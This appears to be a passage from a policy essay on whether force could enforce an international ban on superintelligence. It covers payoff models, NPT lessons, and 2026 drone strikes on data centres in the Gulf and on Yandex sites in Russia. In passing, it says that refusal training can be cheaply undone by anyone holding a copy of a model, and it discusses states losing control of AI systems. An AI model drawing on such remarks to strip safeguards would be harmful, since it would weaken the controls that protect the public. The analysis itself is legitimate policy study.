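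Whether force is needed depends on how governments rank the outcomes. Suppose a government values joint restraint at 3, racing alone at 2 because it might lose control, a race between both at 1, and stopping while its rival races at 0. It does better to stop if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to stop too, and inspectors can provide that confidence without threats. If it instead values racing alone at 4 because it trusts its engineers, it does better to race however confident it is that its rival will stop, and only some kind of penalty can change its mind.

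Katzke and Futerman think the first ranking follows from the facts. Hendrycks and colleagues agree about the danger but doubt that fear will produce restraint. They cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials may accept a more than 10% risk of losing control if the alternative is to fall behind. Current policy fits their view better than Katzke and Futerman's. Trump wants American leadership and no global rules, and his government tightened the chip controls three days before he met Xi. That could change if leaders came to believe in the danger, but something other than the proposal would have to persuade them, because it works only once they believe.

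Everyone would also have to fear a race. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped, the next developer would catch up within a couple of years. That developer might be in a country whose leaders thought the danger was exaggerated, and the coalition would then have to resort to pressure.

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, acknowledges that leaders might be unwilling to commit to military action, which would leave the agreement without a credible deterrent. But he argues that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI companies would probably be frightened enough to stop someone else's.

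That is plausible when the violator is weak. When it is strong, the two decisions carry very different risks. A government that restrains its own companies loses money and perhaps an election, but it may lose its cities if it bombs a nuclear-armed rival. In 1994, fear that North Korea would retaliate against Seoul was enough to keep the United States from striking the North. The United States and China are the most likely places for a superintelligence project, and each could do far more damage to an attacker than North Korea could then.

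Both proposals mention a penalty that avoids this problem. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's, or fit new chips with locks that need regular approval from several countries. Hendrycks and colleagues list joint off-switches among the ways to make MAIM more stable. A government could carry out such a threat without killing anyone, which makes it easier to believe. But the switches would work only on chips that both sides knew about, and engineers would first have to prevent the chips' owners from tampering with them. Each country could also use the switches to cripple the other's AI industry in a dispute over trade or Taiwan, so both would need strong assurance that their chips would keep running if they complied.

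## Do the lessons of nuclear enforcement carry over to AI?

People who fear superintelligence disagree about whether an international ban could prevent it, and both sides cite North Korea. Sceptics call international law largely a fiction, because North Korea joined the NPT and built a bomb anyway. They add that Ukraine gave up its Soviet warheads in 1994 in return for written assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and that Russia later invaded. Defenders of a ban reply that North Korea badly wanted a bomb and still took 21 years after joining the treaty to test one, so the treaty must have achieved something.

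I think the defenders are right that the treaty delayed North Korea, but they overstate the delay. The 21 years include more than six before inspectors arrived, and North Korea would have needed several years to build its plutonium plants with or without a treaty. The best-documented delay is the eight-year freeze at Yongbyon, which came from a separate deal with the United States. The treaty deserves some credit for the freeze too, because its inspectors found the discrepancy that began the crisis.

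An eight-year delay might be harder to maintain in AI. North Korea needed roughly as much plutonium for a bomb in 2002 as in 1994. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of AI ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall about 6,600-fold in eight years, and a ban would have to cover far smaller groups of chips than it did at the start. The delay could still be worth having if researchers used it to learn how to control AI systems at that level.

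### What an attacker can find

A government can bomb only the facilities it can find, and AI facilities look easier to find than uranium enrichment plants. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Miles Brundage argues that computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because they depend on one leading chipmaker, TSMC, and one leading maker of chipmaking machines, ASML. He also thinks it may be quite feasible to track the ten largest data centres, since each costs billions of dollars.

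In April 2026 Iran's armed forces published a video with a map of Stargate UAE, a huge AI data centre under construction near Abu Dhabi. Its location was not public, but two people confirmed it to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). If Iran could find the site during a war, the United States or China could probably find most sites of that size.

Brundage expects the hundred largest data centres to be much harder to track than the top ten, and the thousand largest harder still. Some sceptics of a ban think a government could train an advanced model on tens of thousands of ordinary servers spread across many sites, where satellites would not detect them. They point to the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and stayed hidden from Western intelligence for most of its existence.

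For now, this side of the argument looks weaker. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union broke, had no inspectors, and a germ laboratory uses far less electricity than a large AI training site, which can use as much as a town. Ordinary processors are much slower than specialized chips at training AI, and the chips must constantly exchange results. Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* explains that moving the chips farther apart slows these exchanges, so the same budget buys less training.

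That protection will probably weaken. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that better algorithms, chips and methods of training across many sites will eventually let developers build AI more capable than today's best systems without large data centres. They conclude that the threat of attack could slow AI but is unlikely to stop it permanently. Force is therefore more useful against a large AI project than against a hidden centrifuge plant, but only while dangerous AI requires a large data centre.

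### Trusted inspectors and falling bombs

Some people want an "IAEA for AI", an international body that would inspect data centres and audit the models inside them. Brundage likes the idea but warns that it would not be enough. He thinks such a body needs access to the sites and a reputation for caring only about the facts. He writes that bombs are still falling in Iran, even though the IAEA largely had both there and almost nobody doubted its main conclusions.

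Inspectors could measure Iran's uranium but could not tell whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb, a question on which Israel and the United States disagreed. Brundage calls this the last-mile problem and expects AI to have its own version. An inspector might count every chip in a data centre and still miss that the company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed automated research. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon, which left time to negotiate. Brundage thinks the equivalent period in AI could conceivably be hours or even seconds, though nobody knows.

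His argument shows that accurate inspection alone does not prevent an attack, though it may still offer some protection. Nobody bombed Iran's plants between 2015 and 2018, while Iran and the United States were both keeping to the nuclear deal. Brundage himself finds it plausible that the deal could have prevented the 2025 crisis if it had survived. An AI inspectorate would need a similar agreement on which findings justify an attack and which rule one out.

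### Data centres under fire

Data centres have already proved vulnerable to physical attack. In early March 2026, in the first days of the war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) directly, and another drone landed close enough to damage a third in Bahrain, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. The sites had guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders, but these offered no protection against drones.

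These attacks were acts of war and did not enforce any agreement. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli air strikes, and no treaty limited what Amazon could do in the Gulf. Iran fired missiles at an Amazon site in Bahrain again on 21 July. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reports that Iran justified that attack by citing the company's cloud services for American military intelligence. By 21 July, the United States had also attacked an Iranian data centre.

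More than six months after the first strikes, Amazon had restored only five services at each location, while more than 130 were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. On 15 September Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. But most customers had already moved to other regions, many using backups, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

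Mint's *Decoded* (2026) points out that an attacker can disable a data centre by damaging its power supply or cooling, even if the servers are intact. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, and reportedly shut down all three supercomputers it used to develop AI. UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) reports an investigation's finding that the cooling system, which draws in outside air, had carried soot into the servers and caused short circuits. Cleaning them could take up to six months. UA.NEWS is Ukrainian and has reason to stress the damage, but the explanation is plausible.

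A handful of cheap drones can therefore close a data centre for months. AI sites are larger and easier to hit than the Amazon ones, and they cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity, according to The Wall Street Journal. Losing one would be a serious loss, which means a high *C* in the earlier model. But Amazon's customers resumed work elsewhere from their backups, and an AI developer with a copy of its model and access to other chips could do the same.

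### Would a bombed AI programme go underground?

After Israel destroyed Osirak, Iraq moved its nuclear work to secret sites. The UAE, which has broken no AI agreement, is already rethinking where to put its chips. It had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus on 26 square kilometres of desert, but six people told Reuters that officials were revising the plan, and four of them said the project would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials are also considering air defences and underground halls, though the plan is not final. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is progressing as planned.

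Ukraine is reacting similarly by moving digital infrastructure underground, and Russian businesses are discussing data centres in countries that Moscow considers friendly, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. Most Gulf projects are nevertheless going ahead. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports no broad stoppage in more than $100 billion of construction.

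Suppose a country tries to protect its AI data centers from attack by replacing one 5-gigawatt campus with 25 sites of 200 megawatts, and each site has a 10% chance of surviving an attack. On average, 500 megawatts would survive, half the planned first phase of the Emirati project. Training across many sites would be slower, so fear of attack might hold back the country's largest models even without an attack. But the scattered sites would also be harder to inspect. MIRI's draft treaty requires members to gather their larger groups of chips at declared sites, and after the Gulf strikes a government could see that as preparing a target list for its enemies.

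A bombed AI programme's recovery would depend mostly on its supply of chips. UA.NEWS reports that Yandex may need years to replace its damaged Nvidia processors because of sanctions. If the countries that make chips agreed not to resupply a violator, it might not be able to rebuild in secret the way Iraq did. A country that makes its own advanced chips would not have this problem. In either case, the researchers would keep their knowledge and probably their models.

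A government might also protect its project so well that rivals could no longer sabotage it. MAIM relies mainly on espionage and cyberattacks, with missiles as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect leading projects to have far better security than companies have today, and to use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix flaws in their own software. If sabotage stopped working, rivals could threaten only missile strikes. One of them might then risk nuclear war by firing on a data centre that it wrongly believed was training the government's most advanced system. Such a mistake could happen if the government had begun to hide its work.

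Security may not improve this much, because AI also helps attackers, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that nobody yet knows which side will gain more. They also think an unrestrained race would raise the risk of nuclear war, and they cannot say which risk is greater. But the danger they describe is a serious objection to relying on force, because each attack, or fear of one, gives developers a reason to hide and protect their work, which makes the next attack more violent and more likely to hit the wrong place.

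### When the violator has nuclear weapons

The NPT let the strongest states keep their nuclear weapons, but a ban on superintelligence would mainly have to restrain the two strongest, the United States and China, both of which are nuclear-armed.

Russia's nuclear weapons did not stop Ukraine from striking Yandex sites. Reuters' *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026) reports that one of the sites housed two of the company's three AI supercomputers. But Ukraine had been fighting a Russian invasion for more than four years and had little left to fear from a wider war. Its president described the strikes as "tit-for-tat" for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. An American strike on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese strike on an American one, would start a war between two countries at peace. It would also hit a project that its owner might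 consider vital to national survival, and nobody has claimed that about Yandex's project.

Smaller countries are easier to restrain, usually without force. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centres in the United States in return for advanced American chips. A country this dependent on a supplier, which can refuse the next shipment, resembles the ones that American sanctions deterred from seeking nuclear weapons.

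Force therefore adds less to an AI treaty than it does to the NPT. Export controls may be enough to restrain states that import chips. Force is hard to use against the two leading states, the United States and China, so the threat of it is hard to believe. Iklé's remedy, in which the injured side abandons its own restraint, would be more believable between them. But if superintelligence endangers everyone, restarting a second project in response to the first would only add to the danger.

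### Promising not to use a lead

Even a country that broke no rule could provoke an attack if its rivals feared what it would do with its lead in AI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could lower that fear. They doubt that AI will give any state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to get its way in everything indefinitely, but a rival could start a preventive war merely because it believed AI would. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten the survival of other countries even if AI made doing so easy.

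A public promise is the simplest step, and breaking it would damage America's reputation. The prospect of that damage deters less if the United States has become so powerful that it no longer needs anyone's good opinion. Spending money to show goodwill works badly because an aggressive government would gladly spend the same sum, since it would gain even more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war while it finished its system. Rivals could therefore learn nothing from the spending. Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word, although it would have to value the deposit more than dominating the world.

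Another option is to build AI systems that cannot, or will not, help overpower another country. Rivals would have to verify that every known American system had this limit and that no secret system lacked it. Engineers do not know how to make a model refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a copy of the model can cheaply undo its training to refuse.

All these measures have two problems. Incentives that restrain a country today may not restrain it once it is far more powerful, and its leaders or their aims can change. Libya illustrates the second problem, because the president who bombed Qaddafi's forces in 2011 was not the one who had bargained with him.

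Patell and Guest answer that the United States would not need to reassure its rivals completely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Chinese leaders see a 30% chance that AI can provide such an advantage, a 50% chance that the United States gets it first, and a 40% chance that it would then threaten China's survival. The combined risk is 6%. If American restraint halved the last figure, the risk would fall to 3%, which might be low enough to keep China from considering war. The reassurance would also need to last only until China expected to catch up.

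This is a sensible case for trying, but Patell and Guest's proposal needs a stronger assurance than a nuclear treaty does, because rivals would have to trust a country that already had the dangerous capability. A treaty that also required the United States to stop short of superintelligence would need less trust, because rivals would only have to check that it had stopped.

An AI treaty also could not guarantee the safety of its members' data centres. EnterpriseAM reports that in October 2026 the speaker of Iran's parliament warned Gulf governments not to give land, energy or money to AI companies that he accused of helping to attack Iran. A Gulf state could obey every limit on training and still lose its data centres in a war it had no part in. In the model, *q* would start higher than it does for most NPT members, so the threat against violators would have to be stronger to make compliance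 worthwhile.

### A prize or a danger to its builder

Superintelligence might threaten the state that owns it, which a nuclear weapon usually does not, so governments could disagree even about whether cheating would benefit the cheater. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare two views of a race between two states, assigning illustrative values to each outcome. On the first view, the winner can dominate the loser. On the second, domination is less likely, and racing makes it more likely that both states lose control of their systems. The table shows how much a state gains by racing instead of holding back.

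| What the rival does | Gain from racing if AI is a prize | Gain from racing if it is also a danger |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 4 − 3 = 1 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Races | 2 − 0 = 2 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

They warn readers to rely on the order of the values, not their size. In the first column, racing is better whatever the rival does, so only a penalty could hold both states back. In the second, a state gains nothing by racing if it expects its rival to hold back, and a small penalty would be enough to make it hold back too. It still has reason to race if it expects its rival to race.

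The model used for nuclear weapons leads to a similar conclusion. A government that valued the weapon at 5 complied once the chance of being attacked and stopped exceeded about 35%. If a government values superintelligence at 50 because it expects to rule the world with it, and nothing else changes, that chance has to exceed 84%. No threat against the United States or China is likely to be that reliable. If a government expects superintelligence to destroy it, *B* is negative and the government will comply without a threat, although it will still fear a rival that disagrees.

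Sceptics of a ban think this disagreement is fatal, because governments act on the rewards they perceive. Experts are divided about the danger of AI, and most governments responded only a little even when climate scientists agreed. Decisive evidence about AI might also arrive too late to act on. Defenders reply that most officials have so far thought of AI as a source of better weapons and surveillance, not as something that could replace humanity, and would act very differently if they came to believe it could. A serious accident might persuade them, but it would be unwise to count on one.

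Both sides may be right, since the beliefs that would make a ban possible do not yet exist but could still form. Threatening force is a poor way to spread those beliefs. A government that threatens to bomb a rival's data centre because it fears being dominated confirms that the project is worth having, and may raise *B* for everyone who hears the threat. If it really fears that nobody can control the system, it can show this more convincingly by stopping its own project and letting the rival's inspectors verify this.
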